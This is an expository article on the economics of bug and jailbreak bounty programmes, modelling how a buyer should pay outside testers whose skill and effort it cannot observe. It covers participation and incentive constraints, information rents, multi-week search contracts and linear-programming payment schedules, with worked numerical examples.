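# Paying outside testers to find flaws when their skill cannot be observed

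## Bounties, hidden skill and hidden effort

A bounty is a reward that an organisation pays an outsider for reporting a flaw in one of its products, but only if the report is valid. The organisation, or buyer, may be a software firm, a government agency or a developer of AI systems. The outsiders, or testers, range from full-time security researchers to ordinary users who happen to notice something odd. In most programmes the flaw is a software vulnerability, a weakness in code that an attacker could exploit. AI developers also offer bounties for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. According to the research organisation Rethink Priorities, participants in these programmes are likewise paid for the issues they spot and receive no base salary.

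Many firms run their bounties through a platform, a website that hosts programmes for many buyers and lets almost anyone sign up. Usually, the first person to submit a new and valid report collects the reward (Zrahia, 2024, *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs*). A second tester who finds the same flaw a day later gets nothing, however good the work was.

Buyers can also pay testers by the hour, at a fixed price or through a contest. In a fixed-price test, known in the security trade as a penetration test, the buyer and a specialist agree on the scope and price in advance, and the specialist is paid regardless of what they find. A contest prize goes to the best entry. *The Bugs They Wouldn't Fix Are Breaking the Internet* (TechWell, 2012) describes the best-known hacking contest, Pwn2Own, which began in 2007 and awarded cash, a white jacket and the hacked device to whoever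 wrote the best exploit (a working method of attack). Contests and bounties have different purposes. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, point out that a contest organiser typically wants the best entry to be as good as possible, while someone who sends a crowd to look for an object just wants it to be found.

A bounty buyer pays only for results, but gives up control over who searches, which parts of the product they look at, and whether anyone looks at all. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *Bug Bounties Are Not Security*, calls rewards a reasonable addition to a security programme but no substitute for hiring analysts and testers. He cites Moshe Yudkowsky, who compares relying on bounties to a company scrapping its delivery trucks, tossing the packages into the street and offering a reward to anybody who delivers one.

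### Early proposals

The idea that the price paid for flaws could also measure a product's quality dates from the early 2000s. Schechter (2002), in *How to Buy Better Testing*, proposed a market for defect reports in which competition among testers would set that price. His companion paper of the same year, *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, called the measure of quality the "cost to break", meaning the lowest expected cost at which anyone could discover and exploit a vulnerability. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, recast the proposal as an auction with one buyer and many sellers, where the price starts low and rises until a tester accepts it. Brokers were already in business by then. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* describes firms such as iDefense, which paid finders for each vulnerability and shared the information with their clients. By 2006 people were using "vulnerability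 market" for at least four things: bounties, brokers, insurance against attacks, and tradable contracts that pay out if a security failure occurs.

### What the buyer cannot see

Suppose a buyer hires a tester for 20 hours at $50 an hour and receives a $1,000 invoice and a report that lists no flaws. The product may have no flaw that this tester could have found, the tester may have searched hard and missed one, or the tester may have spent the week on something else. The report and the fee are the same in all three cases, so a tester who cares only about money does best by not working. Economists call this problem of hidden effort moral hazard. A fixed price has the same defect. A specialist firm that hopes for repeat business still has a reason to work, but a pseudonymous stranger has much less reason to.

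The standard remedy is to tie pay to something the buyer can observe. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the usual model, in which a worker privately chooses an action and bears its cost, the action makes some outcomes more likely than others, and the buyer sees only the outcome. The contract is therefore a payment schedule that lists one payment for each outcome the buyer can observe. A plain bounty, which pays a sum for a valid report and nothing otherwise, is about the simplest such schedule. It stops rewarding idleness, but it moves the risk of a fruitless search onto testers, who, as Ozment notes, bear the cost of searching whether or not they find anything to sell.

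The buyer also cannot see a tester's skill. Asking about it doesn't help, because testers can claim any skill level without penalty and know how the buyer will use the answer. They will all claim to be experts if that earns a higher day rate. The buyer might instead offer experts a smaller bounty, reasoning that they find flaws easily and need less encouragement, but then testers will all claim to be beginners. Economists call this problem adverse selection, or hidden information.

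Ozment argued that testers from different countries would value their work differently, and that a buyer in his auction who wanted to correct for this would first have to tell the groups apart. He thought this would be extremely difficult in a market where testers must be able to stay anonymous and any user might take part. Some users come across a flaw by accident, so their cost of discovery is close to zero, and the buyer cannot identify them beforehand.

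### Two ways to model skill

Let *b* be the bounty, *p* a tester's chance of finding a flaw if they search, and *c* the money value of the time and effort a search takes. Suppose the tester is risk neutral, meaning they care only about average earnings, and for now has no rivals. The tester then expects to gain *pb* − *c* from searching, and searches if the bounty is at least *c*/*p*. Theorists have modeled skill both as a high *p* and as a low *c*. A tester's *type* is whichever of these the tester knows and the buyer does not.

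*Crowdsearch*, by Gersbach and colleagues, models skill as cost. In its main model, every tester who searches has the same probability of finding the object, but each tester has a private cost, which the paper interprets as ability. Only testers whose cost is below some threshold take part. An earlier version, *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* (2023), applied this directly to bounties. *Crowdsearch* contrasts its approach with a contest model by Ghosh and Kleinberg, in which everybody knows the cost of entering and each contestant privately knows how good their own entry will be. That model is closer to treating skill as *p*. *Crowdsearch* also has an extension in which both cost and the chance of success vary between testers, but the chances are common knowledge, so the buyer still lacks information only about cost.

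It matters whether skill changes a tester's cost of searching, *c*, or the chance of finding a flaw, *p*, even though only the ratio *c*/*p* decides whether a lone tester responds to a bounty. In a hypothetical example, one tester finds a flaw half the time at a cost of $1,000, and another finds one a fifth of the time at a cost of $400. Both start searching when the bounty reaches $2,000, so the buyer cannot tell them apart by how they respond to it. Yet a search by the first tester is two and a half times as likely to find the flaw. If testers differed only in cost, everyone who searched would be equally useful to the buyer, and skill would affect only who searches.

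Results about rewards can depend on which kind of skill a model assumes. In *Crowdsearch*, Gersbach and colleagues find that a single prize for one winner draws the most searchers but is not always best for the buyer once the payout is counted. Earlier models in which entries differ in quality had not separated these two goals in this way, and *Crowdsearch* attributes the difference to its assumption that searchers' private information concerns only their costs. A claim about the "best" bounty therefore needs a note of the kind of skill assumed.

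### The terms of a contract

Suppose a thorough search costs any tester $1,000. A skilled tester who searches finds a flaw with probability 1/2, a less skilled one with probability 1/5, and nobody finds anything without searching. A tester's type is their probability of finding a flaw if they search, and only the tester knows it.

The *participation constraint* requires that a tester expect to gain at least as much from taking part as from staying out. A skilled tester expects to receive half the bounty, so covering the $1,000 cost of searching takes a bounty of at least $2,000. A less skilled tester expects to receive a fifth of the bounty, so covering the same cost takes at least $5,000. If the bounty is between these amounts, only skilled testers search. Schechter used the same logic when he wrote that a standing reward would bring in anyone who believed they could find a vulnerability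 for less than the reward.

Suppose the buyer wants both kinds of tester and sets the bounty at $5,000. The less skilled tester breaks even on average. The skilled one expects to earn $2,500 and spends $1,000, for an expected surplus of $1,500. This surplus is an *information rent*, the amount a skilled tester earns above cost because the buyer cannot tell them from a less skilled one. A buyer who could recognise skill would offer the skilled tester a bounty of $2,000, which would leave no surplus.

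To get testers to sort themselves by skill, the buyer could offer a *menu*, a set of payment schedules from which each tester picks one. For example, the first schedule could be the $5,000 bounty alone, and the second a $600 retainer, paid whatever happens, plus $3,000 for a valid report. A skilled tester who intends to search expects $2,500 from the first schedule and $2,100 from the second, and so picks the first. A less skilled tester who intends to search expects $1,000 from the first and $1,200 from the second, and so picks the second. The buyer can then infer the skill of each of these testers from the schedule they choose.

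Offering a choice of schedules works only because the two types of tester differ in their chance of success. If they differed only in cost, every tester who planned to search would expect the same income from a given schedule, so they would all choose the same one.

Unfortunately this menu has a hole in it. Having taken the retainer, the less skilled tester can search, which leaves $1,200 − $1,000 = $200, or do nothing and keep $600. Doing nothing wins. The menu violates the *incentive constraint*, the requirement that a tester does best by choosing both the schedule and the effort meant for their type. Here the testers choose the right schedules and one of them then puts in the wrong effort. To make the less skilled tester search, the payment for a find must exceed the payment for coming back empty-handed by at least $5,000, since a fifth of that difference has to cover the $1,000 cost.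 A retainer cannot stand in for any part of it. (It would also attract people with no skill whatever, who would be glad of the $600.)

The last term is *limited liability*, which means that payments cannot be negative, so the buyer cannot fine a tester who finds nothing. An example from Dütting and colleagues shows the loss this rule causes even when the buyer knows the worker's abilities perfectly. The worker can do nothing, do light work at a cost of 1, or do heavy work at a cost of 2. Doing nothing produces a result worth 0. Light work produces a result worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. Heavy work produces a result worth 7 with probability 5/6 and a result worth 1 otherwise.

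If the buyer pays 1 for the middling result and 3 for the top one, the worker gains 1 from light work and only 2/3 from heavy work, so he does the light work. If the buyer instead pays nothing for the middling result and still pays 3 for the top one, the worker gains 1/2 from either kind of work. By the usual convention, he settles the tie in the buyer's favour and does the heavy work, which raises the buyer's expected profit from 2 to 3.5. In a bounty programme, a reward for minor findings can likewise draw testers away from the harder search.

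The worker still ends up 1/2 above cost. If fines were allowed, the buyer could lower every payment by 1/2, turning the payment of zero into a fine of 1/2. The worker's choice between light and heavy work would not change, but the worker would earn nothing above cost. Limited liability rules this out. The surplus therefore comes from hidden effort together with the ban on fines. It is not an information rent, because no one's skill is hidden in the example. A buyer who also faces hidden skill may end up paying both this surplus and an information rent.

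### The revelation principle

Buyers could try more elaborate procedures than a menu, such as interviews, rounds of bargaining or rewards that depend on earlier answers. The revelation principle, a standard result in economic theory, implies that a buyer can achieve the same result as any such procedure by asking testers for their type and attaching a payment schedule and an effort level to each answer, chosen so that every tester does best by answering honestly and exerting the assigned effort. A buyer who wants the best arrangement with one tester therefore needs to consider only menus with one schedule for each type, subject to the participation and incentive constraints.

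Even with this principle, the buyer cannot simply ask testers how skilled they are. The buyer has to make honest answers worth the tester's while, which often means paying the information rent. The principle reduces an endless list of possible procedures to a problem that a computer can often solve as a linear program when the number of types and outcomes is finite. It also assumes that the buyer knows which types exist, how common each one is, and what each can find at what cost, though few buyers of security testing have accurate numbers for these. Dütting and colleagues count this dependence on exact inputs among the main drawbacks of optimal contracts even without hidden skill, because small errors in the assumed probabilities or costs can change the answer.

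## Paying one tester: what hidden skill costs the buyer

A small hypothetical example shows how much hidden skill costs the buyer. A product contains exactly one flaw, and the buyer knows the flaw exists but not where it is. Searching costs any tester $1,000. A skilled tester who searches finds the flaw with probability 0.6, and an unskilled one with probability 0.2. The buyer cannot observe the tester's skill or whether they search. The buyer also deals with only one tester at a time, and competition between testers would change the results.

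The unskilled tester has the same odds and cost as the less skilled one in the earlier bounty example, so recruiting both kinds still takes a bounty of at least $5,000. The skilled tester is more able than the one in that example and expects to earn $3,000 from a $5,000 bounty. Testing costs them $1,000, so their information rent is $2,000. A bounty of $1,667 recruits only skilled testers and leaves them no rent, since 0.6 × $1,667 is about $1,000.

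### Recruiting everyone or only the skilled

Let *V* be the value to the buyer of having the flaw found, and *s* the probability that the tester is skilled. The buyer's expected profit is *s*(0.6*V* − 1,000) with the low bounty and (0.2 + 0.4*s*)(*V* − 5,000) with the high bounty.

It is easier to compare the two by asking what changes when the buyer raises the bounty from $1,667 to $5,000. If the tester is unskilled, they now search, and the buyer gains 0.2*V* − 1,000 after paying them. If the tester is skilled, they would have searched anyway and now cost $2,000 more. So the high bounty is better when

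(1 − *s*)(0.2*V* − 1,000) > 2,000*s*, which rearranges to *V* > 5,000(1 + *s*)/(1 − *s*).

When half of all testers are skilled, the threshold is $15,000. The table shows the buyer's expected profit around that point. In the last column, the buyer can recognise skill and pays each kind of tester the least that kind will accept.

| Value of the flaw | Bounty of $1,667 | Bounty of $5,000 | Skill visible |
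| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $12,000 | $3,100 | $2,800 | $3,800 |
| $15,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| $20,000 | $5,500 | $6,000 | $7,000 |

Hidden skill costs the buyer something in every row, but for different reasons. When the flaw is worth $20,000, the buyer recruits everyone and loses an average of $1,000 in rent, which goes to a tester. When the flaw is worth $12,000, the buyer recruits only the skilled and loses $700 because a worthwhile search never happens. An unskilled search is worth its cost whenever the flaw is worth more than $5,000, so the buyer turns away worthwhile work at any value between $5,000 and $15,000.

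The threshold rises quickly with the share of skilled testers, from $7,500 when a fifth of them are skilled to $45,000 when four fifths are. As a result, a more skilled pool of testers can make the flaw less likely to be found. Suppose the flaw is worth $12,000 and the skilled share rises from 40% to 45%. The buyer's best bounty drops from $5,000 to $1,667, and the chance that anyone finds the flaw falls from 36% to 27%.

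### Why a menu does not cut the rent

When the only outcomes are found or not found, any separate payment schedule the buyer offers unskilled testers will also appeal to skilled ones.

Any schedule here sets a payment *w* for finding nothing and an extra amount *D* for finding the flaw. As with the retainer menu, *D* must be at least $5,000 to get an unskilled tester to search. A skilled tester who picks the same schedule and searches gains *w* + 0.6*D* − 1,000, which is at least $2,000 because *w* cannot be negative. Adding other schedules to the menu cannot lower this minimum, since the skilled tester can always choose this one.

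Allowing fines, so that *w* could be negative, would not help either. The unskilled tester must still break even, and on any schedule that makes both testers search, the skilled tester earns 0.4*D* more. Since *D* must be at least $5,000, the gap is again at least $2,000. This rent therefore comes from hidden skill and would remain without limited liability, unlike the surplus in the light-work and heavy-work example.

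The buyer could flip a coin to decide whether to accept a tester who claims to be unskilled. This would halve the skilled tester's gain from pretending, to $1,000, but it would also halve the number of searches by unskilled testers. Because both fall in proportion, accepting all of these testers is better than accepting half whenever accepting half is better than accepting none.

*D* has to be large enough to motivate the unskilled tester, but each dollar of it is worth three times as much to the skilled one. Dütting and colleagues note that when there are only two outcomes and only effort is hidden, the best contract reduces to a fixed share of the buyer's reward, so the buyer has little to design. If testers could return several kinds of finding, and skilled and unskilled testers returned them in different proportions, the buyer would have more ways to structure the payments, and a linear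 program would become useful.

The rent also depends on effort being hidden. If the buyer could watch the search, they could pay any tester $1,000 to do it, and none would earn a surplus.

### When the search takes weeks

Most searches last longer than one attempt, and a tester who keeps finding nothing begins to doubt that there is anything to find. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) models this kind of work. The paper was written with contract farming, technology adoption and book publishing in mind, but its model is easy to apply to testing. A flaw exists with some known probability. Each week the tester privately decides whether to search, at a fixed cost. If the flaw exists and the tester searches, they find it that week with a probability that depends on their skill, which only they know.

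If a tester searches for a week and finds nothing, that is evidence that the flaw does not exist, and it is stronger evidence when the tester is skilled. Suppose, for illustration, that the flaw exists with probability 0.8 and a week of searching costs $1,000. If the flaw exists, a skilled tester has a 0.6 chance of finding it each week, and an unskilled tester has a 0.2 chance. The odds that the flaw exists start at 4 to 1, and each failed week multiplies them by 0.4 for a skilled tester and by 0.8 for an unskilled one. After four failed weeks, the skilled tester puts the chance of a flaw at 9%, and the unskilled tester puts it at 62%.

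Searching for another week is worthwhile as long as the chance that the flaw exists, times the weekly chance of finding it if it does, times its value, is at least $1,000. If the flaw is worth $10,000, a skilled tester should stop after four weeks and an unskilled one after seven. If it is worth $6,500, the skilled tester should stop after three weeks and the unskilled one after just one. A skilled tester is more likely to find an existing flaw in any given week, but a week of failure is also stronger evidence that there is no flaw. Either effect can be larger, so the best stopping time need not rise with skill, and a buyer who sees a tester quit early cannot infer much from it.

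Halac and colleagues first show that the buyer has no difficulty if they can observe either skill or effort. A buyer who sees effort pays a weekly wage equal to its cost. A buyer who sees skill effectively sells the project to the tester by charging an upfront fee and letting the tester collect the full value of a find. In both cases the search lasts as long as it should and the buyer keeps the whole gain.

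When skill and effort are both hidden, the skilled tester still searches for the efficient length of time, but the unskilled tester typically stops too early, and the buyer sometimes excludes unskilled testers altogether. This happens because the buyer can deter an unskilled tester from taking the skilled tester's contract by adding a heavy penalty for failure, which an unskilled tester is more likely to pay. Such a penalty doesn't keep a skilled tester from taking the unskilled tester's contract, because a skilled tester can imitate an unskilled one by slacking. In the constructed example, a skilled tester who searches in a third of the weeks, chosen at random, has the same 0.2 weekly chance of success as an unskilled tester, for a third of the work. A skilled tester can therefore gain more from any contract than an unskilled one can.

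### Deadlines and bonuses

The buyer can still change only the length of the unskilled tester's contract. The next table continues the constructed example. For each deadline, it shows the smallest constant bounty that keeps an unskilled tester searching to the end, with no fees or fines, and each kind of tester's expected gain from that offer.

| Deadline | Bounty | Chance the unskilled tester finds the flaw | Unskilled tester's gain | Skilled tester's gain |
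| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | $6,250 | 16% | $0 | $2,000 |
| 2 weeks | $6,563 | 29% | $50 | $2,890 |
| 4 weeks | $7,441 | 47% | $353 | $3,724 |
| 7 weeks | $9,768 | 63% | $1,615 | $5,515 |

The last column shows the smallest profit the buyer must leave a skilled tester, who could always take the contract meant for an unskilled one. Each extension of that contract raises this profit, so a buyer who expects many skilled testers shortens the contract.

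Only the last week's work is harder to motivate, but the bounty rises for every week because the early bounty has to match the late one. If the buyer offered $6,250 in the first week and $7,441 in the fourth, the tester could sit out the first week and do the same amount of searching later for more money. Halac and colleagues call this a dynamic agency effect.

If the flaw is worth $10,000, it is efficient for an unskilled tester to search for seven weeks, but at a bounty of $9,768 the buyer keeps only $232 if the tester finds it. Under a constant bounty, the buyer would do best with a four-week deadline even if they knew the tester was unskilled. The buyer could recover the unskilled tester's gain by charging an entry fee, which would remove this reason for stopping early, but the skilled tester would still keep a rent.

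Halac, Kartik and Liu allow fees in their main model. The unskilled tester can either pay the buyer up front and receive a bonus for success, or receive an advance and pay penalties for failure, as when a publisher reclaims an author's advance. A pseudonymous stranger seems unlikely to sign either contract. In their *Supplementary Appendix for “Optimal Contracts for Experimentation”*, they solve a version closer to a bounty, in which the tester never has to pay the buyer. This solution covers only testers who do not discount the future, and only cases where a skilled tester ought to search for longer than an unskilled one. Both kinds then stop no later than is efficient, the unskilled tester stops no later than the skilled one, and a constant bonus is enough for the unskilled tester's contract.

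Both can also earn a surplus. But an unskilled tester earns nothing above cost if their contract lasts a single period, a correction Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017) made in *Clarifications for “Optimal Contracts for Experimentation”*. This matches the first row of the table and the one-flaw example, where the formula in the correction gives $1,000/0.2 = $5,000, as before.

If testers prefer money sooner, the best bonus rises over time. When a dollar next week is worth 90 cents today, the bonuses that leave an unskilled tester just willing to search each week of the four-week contract rise from $7,204 to $7,441. The later bonuses are larger because the tester has lost confidence. This increase is too small to reward a tester for finding a flaw in week one and reporting it in week four. If the bounty rose fast enough to make up for the delay, testers would gain by delaying their reports. Halac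 and colleagues prove that under the contracts they derive, a tester always does best by disclosing a success at once.

The buyer shortens the unskilled tester's search only when the flaw might not exist. If everyone knows that it does, another week of searching is worth as much late as early. Halac and colleagues find that the buyer then faces the same all-or-nothing choice as in the one-flaw example, and either excludes the unskilled tester or, given a long enough horizon, lets them search to the end. In their model, too, a larger share of skilled testers can lead to shorter contracts for the unskilled and a lower overall success rate. They conclude that a high success rate is neither necessary nor sufficient for inferring that the underlying environment is good.

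The theory has a gap where a bounty buyer might most want help. A skilled tester who took the four-week contract above would quit after three weeks, while an unskilled tester would carry on. The buyer therefore cannot assume that the skilled tester will work longer than the unskilled one when calculating how much rent a contract gives away. When it is efficient for the skilled tester to search for at most as long as the unskilled one, Halac and colleagues could characterise the best contracts only without discounting. Their result that unskilled testers never search for too long holds in general.

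### When the expert has a hunch

So far, skill has meant a better chance of finding a flaw. An expert may also have a private opinion about whether a flaw exists, which affects what they look for. In *Brave New Data*, Zou (2026) asks how to pay such an expert. Zou's example is a firm deciding whether to include a task in a dataset for evaluating AI models. The equivalent here could be a buyer deciding whether to release a component that may be flawed.

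The expert starts with a private probability that the component is flawed. The buyer knows only that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The expert reports this probability, truthfully or not, then privately chooses whether to look for proof of a flaw or proof of soundness, and how hard to look. Effort *q* runs from 0 to 1 and costs *kq*²/2, so *k* measures how expensive searching is. An expert who looks for a flaw finds proof with probability *q* if the flaw exists and never otherwise, and the search for soundness works the same way. The expert can hide proof but cannot fake it. Finally, the buyer sees the report and any proof the expert discloses, pays based on both, and makes a decision. The buyer loses 1 from a wrong decision, and payments cannot be negative.

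A buyer who knew the expert's opinion would want the expert to search for whichever answer the expert thinks less likely. Suppose the expert puts the chance of a flaw at 30%. With no further search, the buyer releases the component and is wrong 30% of the time. If the expert looks for a flaw at effort 0.5, they catch half of the flawed cases, and the error rate falls to 15%. If they instead look for proof of soundness at the same effort, they find it 35% of the time. When they don't find it, soundness is still slightly more likely than a flaw, so the buyer releases the component either way and the error rate stays at 30%. Looking for proof of the likelier answer helps only if the expert searches so hard that failing to find it makes the other answer more likely.

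Hidden effort alone doesn't change this preference, but it does raise the price of effort. The buyer must pay *kq*² in expectation for effort that costs the expert half as much, and so asks for less effort.

Hidden opinions hurt the buyer more. The buyer would like to offer experts who think a flaw is unlikely a large reward for proving there is one, and experts who think a flaw is likely a large reward for proving there is none. But an expert who is nearly certain of a flaw will then claim to think it unlikely and easily collect the large reward for proving it.

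Zou shows that this conflict leads the buyer to offer the same reward whatever the expert believes. Suppose the buyer wants two experts to look for a flaw, and one puts its probability at 20% and the other at 80%. At equal effort, an extra dollar of reward is worth four times as much to the second. If the buyer offered the first expert a larger reward, the second would claim to share the first one's opinion. The buyer could prevent this by paying the second a fee for silence, but a fee large enough to work would tempt the first expert to claim the second one's opinion. Honest reporting therefore requires rewards that stay level or rise with the expert's confidence in a flaw. The buyer would prefer rewards that fall as confidence rises, because proof that overturns an expectation is worth more than proof that confirms it. Since falling rewards would lead experts to lie, the best the buyer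 can do is keep them level.

The resulting contract pays nothing for silence and a fixed amount for each kind of proof, whatever the expert reported. The buyer still uses the report to decide what silence means. Zou proves that a contract of this form is optimal, though others may do equally well. Honesty is rather fragile under this contract because the expert's pay does not depend on the report, so the expert gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth.

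### One reward or two

The buyer must still choose the two rewards. Zou finds that they should be equal when *k* is below about 0.10, but that above this level the buyer should reward only one kind of proof, even though nothing in the model makes flaws more important than soundness.

Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong decision costs $100,000. A search at full effort then costs *k*/2 times that amount, so the switch comes when a full search costs about $5,000. Below that point, equal rewards lead every expert to look for evidence for the answer they already believe. Because searching is cheap, a modest reward gets them to search very thoroughly. If an expert searches at full effort and reports nothing, that is practically proof of the opposite answer, so the buyer learns the answer whether or not the expert finds evidence.

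As searching gets harder, experts search less and their silence becomes ambiguous. The buyer is now paying many experts for confirmations that were easy to find. If the buyer drops one reward, say the one for confirming soundness, experts who think the component is sound can earn money only by looking for and finding a flaw. They consider this unlikely, but it would change the decision. Experts who already suspect a flaw keep looking for one, and the buyer cannot stop them from collecting the reward.

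At the switching point, by Zou's figures, the reward rises from about $16,100 to $18,500 on this scale, but the chance of paying it falls from 73% to 45%, so the expected payment drops from about $11,800 to $8,300. The buyer's error rate also rises, from roughly 1.6% to 5.1% by Zou's formulas. The extra mistakes cost the buyer about $3,500, the same as the saving, so the buyer is indifferent. At any higher search cost, the saving exceeds the cost of the extra mistakes.

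A second break occurs at a *k* of about 0.28, or $14,000 for a full search. Solving Zou's equations at that point shows the single reward falling abruptly from around $35,000 to $8,000. Above it, experts who already strongly suspect a flaw add nothing by searching, because the buyer would withhold the component whether or not they found proof, but they still get paid if they find it. The buyer can't exclude these experts without knowing their opinion, so the buyer cuts the reward for everybody.

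An ordinary bounty rewards proof of flaws and pays nothing for proof of soundness, so it resembles Zou's high-cost contract. This supports using bounties for difficult searches, but less than it seems to, because the two answers are symmetric in Zou's model and rewarding only proof of soundness would work just as well there. Buyers of security testing reward flaws partly because a working exploit is easy to recognise, whereas conclusive proof that a large product has no flaws is seldom available. Without such proof, the buyer cannot reward both answers equally, even when the search cost is low.

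The model differs greatly from a typical bounty programme in other ways too. It has one expert, so nobody races to report first. Possible experts differ only in their private opinion about the answer, not in ability or search cost. Zou regards the evenly spread opinions and the exact cost formula as inessential, but says the clear conflict over what to search for depends on having two states and two possible decisions. A real product may contain dozens of flaws of different severity, and the buyer has to choose which to fix as well as whether to release. The model's expert has no stake in that decision, while a tester who uses the product may care a great deal about it. Proof in the model is always genuine, so the buyer spends nothing on triage, the work of checking whether a report is valid, new and serious.

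## Computing the payment schedule with a linear program

If testers can return several findings, or findings of different severity, the buyer has to set many payments, and each one affects who searches and how hard. A linear program can find the cheapest combination of payments. Each unknown in a linear program is multiplied only by known constants, and standard software solves even large programs quickly.

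### Writing the program

The buyer begins by listing the possible types of tester, the effort levels a tester could choose, and the outcomes the buyer can observe. The outcomes could be the number of valid findings, or the severity grades that an AI developer assigns to jailbreaks. The program then needs four inputs:

- *s*(*i*), the share of testers who are of type *i*, also called the buyer's prior
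- *f*(*x* | *i*, *e*), the probability of outcome *x* when a tester of type *i* exerts effort *e*
- *c*(*i*, *e*), the cost of that effort to that tester
- *v*(*x*), the value of outcome *x* to the buyer.

The unknowns are the payments. Let *t*(*i*, *x*) be the payment for outcome *x* to a tester who has claimed to be type *i*. The buyer also decides which effort *a*(*i*) each type should exert, which may be none. For a given set of efforts, the buyer minimises the expected payment,

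Σᵢ *s*(*i*) Σₓ *f*(*x* | *i*, *a*(*i*)) *t*(*i*, *x*).

Limited liability requires *t*(*i*, *x*) ≥ 0 for every type and outcome. The participation constraint requires, for every type *i*,

Σₓ *f*(*x* | *i*, *a*(*i*)) *t*(*i*, *x*) − *c*(*i*, *a*(*i*)) ≥ 0.

The incentive constraint requires, for every true type *i*, every claimed type *j* and every effort *e*,

Σₓ *f*(*x* | *i*, *a*(*i*)) *t*(*i*, *x*) − *c*(*i*, *a*(*i*)) ≥ Σₓ *f*(*x* | *i*, *e*) *t*(*j*, *x*) − *c*(*i*, *e*).

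The left side is what a tester earns by being honest and doing the assigned work, and the right side is what the same tester earns by claiming to be type *j* and exerting effort *e*. The buyer has to check every combination of claim and effort, because a tester may gain by lying and slacking together even when neither alone would help. The skilled tester who imitates an unskilled one by searching in a third of the weeks is both lying about their type and slacking.

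If testers can always idle at no cost, the participation constraint is redundant, because an idle tester is never paid less than zero and the assigned work must be at least as good for the tester as idling. *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2022) makes this assumption and drops the constraint.

The program is linear only because the buyer has fixed the efforts in advance. If the efforts were also variables, the objective would multiply payments by probabilities that depend on those efforts. The buyer therefore solves a separate program for each assignment of efforts to types, subtracts the minimum payment from the expected value of the findings, and chooses the most profitable assignment.

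Dütting and colleagues trace this approach to the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, who studied hidden effort alone. When only effort is hidden, the buyer solves one program for each effort level. When skill is hidden too, the buyer solves one for each way of assigning effort levels to types, so *n* effort levels and *T* types require *n*ᵀ programs. With 10 types, three effort levels and five outcomes, each program has only 50 payments, 10 participation constraints and 290 incentive constraints, but there are 59,049 programs to solve. With 20 types, there are about 3.5 billion.

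Some assignments have no solution. In the one-flaw example, no menu can make unskilled testers search while skilled ones stay idle. A skilled tester gains more than an unskilled one from searching under the unskilled tester's schedule, so the buyer would have to pay the skilled tester a larger sum for doing nothing. The unskilled tester would then claim to be skilled and collect that sum instead.

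Even a buyer who knows the tester's skill may be unable to induce the effort level they want. Dütting and colleagues give a result of Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz that no payment schedule can induce an effort level if some mixture of other efforts produces the same outcomes equally often at a lower average cost. Suppose a full search finds a flaw with probability 0.6 and costs the tester $1,000, and a partial search finds it with probability 0.4 and costs $800. A tester who did a full search two thirds of the time and otherwise idled would also succeed with probability 0.4, but at an average cost of $667, so no payment schedule can make the partial search the tester's best choice.

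### A product with two flaws

In a constructed example, a product contains two flaws. A single search costs $1,000 and covers the whole product. A skilled tester who searches finds each flaw with probability 0.6, and an unskilled one with probability 0.2. Finding one flaw is independent of finding the other. The buyer wants both types of tester to search.

A skilled searcher returns no findings with probability 0.16, one with probability 0.48 and two with probability 0.36. For an unskilled searcher these probabilities are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The table compares several payment schedules, none of which pays for an empty report. The last two columns show expected pay before subtracting the $1,000 cost of searching.

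| Payment schedule | Unskilled tester's expected pay | Skilled tester's expected pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2,500 for each finding | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| $3,125 for exactly one finding, if testers report everything | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| $3,125 for exactly one finding, if testers hide the second | $1,125 | $2,625 |
| $2,778 for the first finding, nothing for the second | $1,000 | $2,333 |

A flat bounty of $2,500 per finding just covers the unskilled tester's cost and gives the skilled tester an expected $3,000, the same as in the one-flaw example. The solution to the program as written above is to pay $3,125 for exactly one finding and nothing for two. This halves the skilled tester's expected pay, because skilled testers often find both flaws and then earn nothing.

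But a tester who has found both flaws can report one and withhold the other. The skilled tester's expected pay is then $2,625, and the buyer never learns of more than one flaw. The program doesn't account for this because it treats the number of flaws found as observable, when the buyer sees only the number reported.

The remedy is to require that reporting more findings never earns a tester less, that is, *t*(*i*, 2) ≥ *t*(*i*, 1) ≥ *t*(*i*, 0), which are also linear constraints. The buyer then pays $2,778 for the first finding and nothing extra for the second, and the skilled tester expects $2,333. A tester with two findings earns the same whether or not they report the second. The model assumes that testers settle such ties in the buyer's favour. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020) point out in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* that a buyer can break ties by adding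 a tiny share of the buyer's own reward to each payment.

The same rule applies to severity. If a moderate flaw earned more than a critical one, a tester might show only the moderate part of a critical flaw. Optimal contracts can pay less for better results, which Dütting and colleagues describe as unnatural. In a bounty programme, testers could also easily exploit such payments.

As in the one-flaw example, a menu of schedules does no better than a single schedule, because skilled testers can always choose the schedule meant for unskilled ones. Any schedule that makes an unskilled tester search and never lowers pay for an extra finding gives a skilled searcher an expected pay of at least $2,333. An unskilled tester's expected pay must be at least the $1,000 cost of searching. The single schedule reaches both minimums.

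### Why the second finding earns nothing

The solution follows from the likelihood ratio of each outcome, which is how often skilled testers produce it relative to unskilled testers. Skilled testers are 1.5 times as likely to return exactly one finding (0.48/0.32) and nine times as likely to return two (0.36/0.04). For each dollar added to the unskilled tester's expected pay, a payment for exactly one finding therefore adds $1.50 to the skilled tester's expected pay, while a payment for two findings adds $9. Because the buyer wants to motivate the unskilled tester as cheaply as possible, it pays for exactly one finding.

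Under the rule against hiding, the buyer can no longer reward exactly one finding, so the comparison is now between a payment for finding at least one flaw and an extra payment for finding a second. Skilled searchers find at least one flaw 0.84/0.36 = 2.33 times as often as unskilled ones, which is still far below the ratio of nine for finding two.

An empty report has an even lower ratio, 0.25, but paying for it would weaken the incentive to search. An unskilled tester who searches returns an empty report 64% of the time, while one who idles always does. Each dollar paid for an empty report would therefore reduce the gain from searching by 36 cents, which the buyer would have to make up through other payments.

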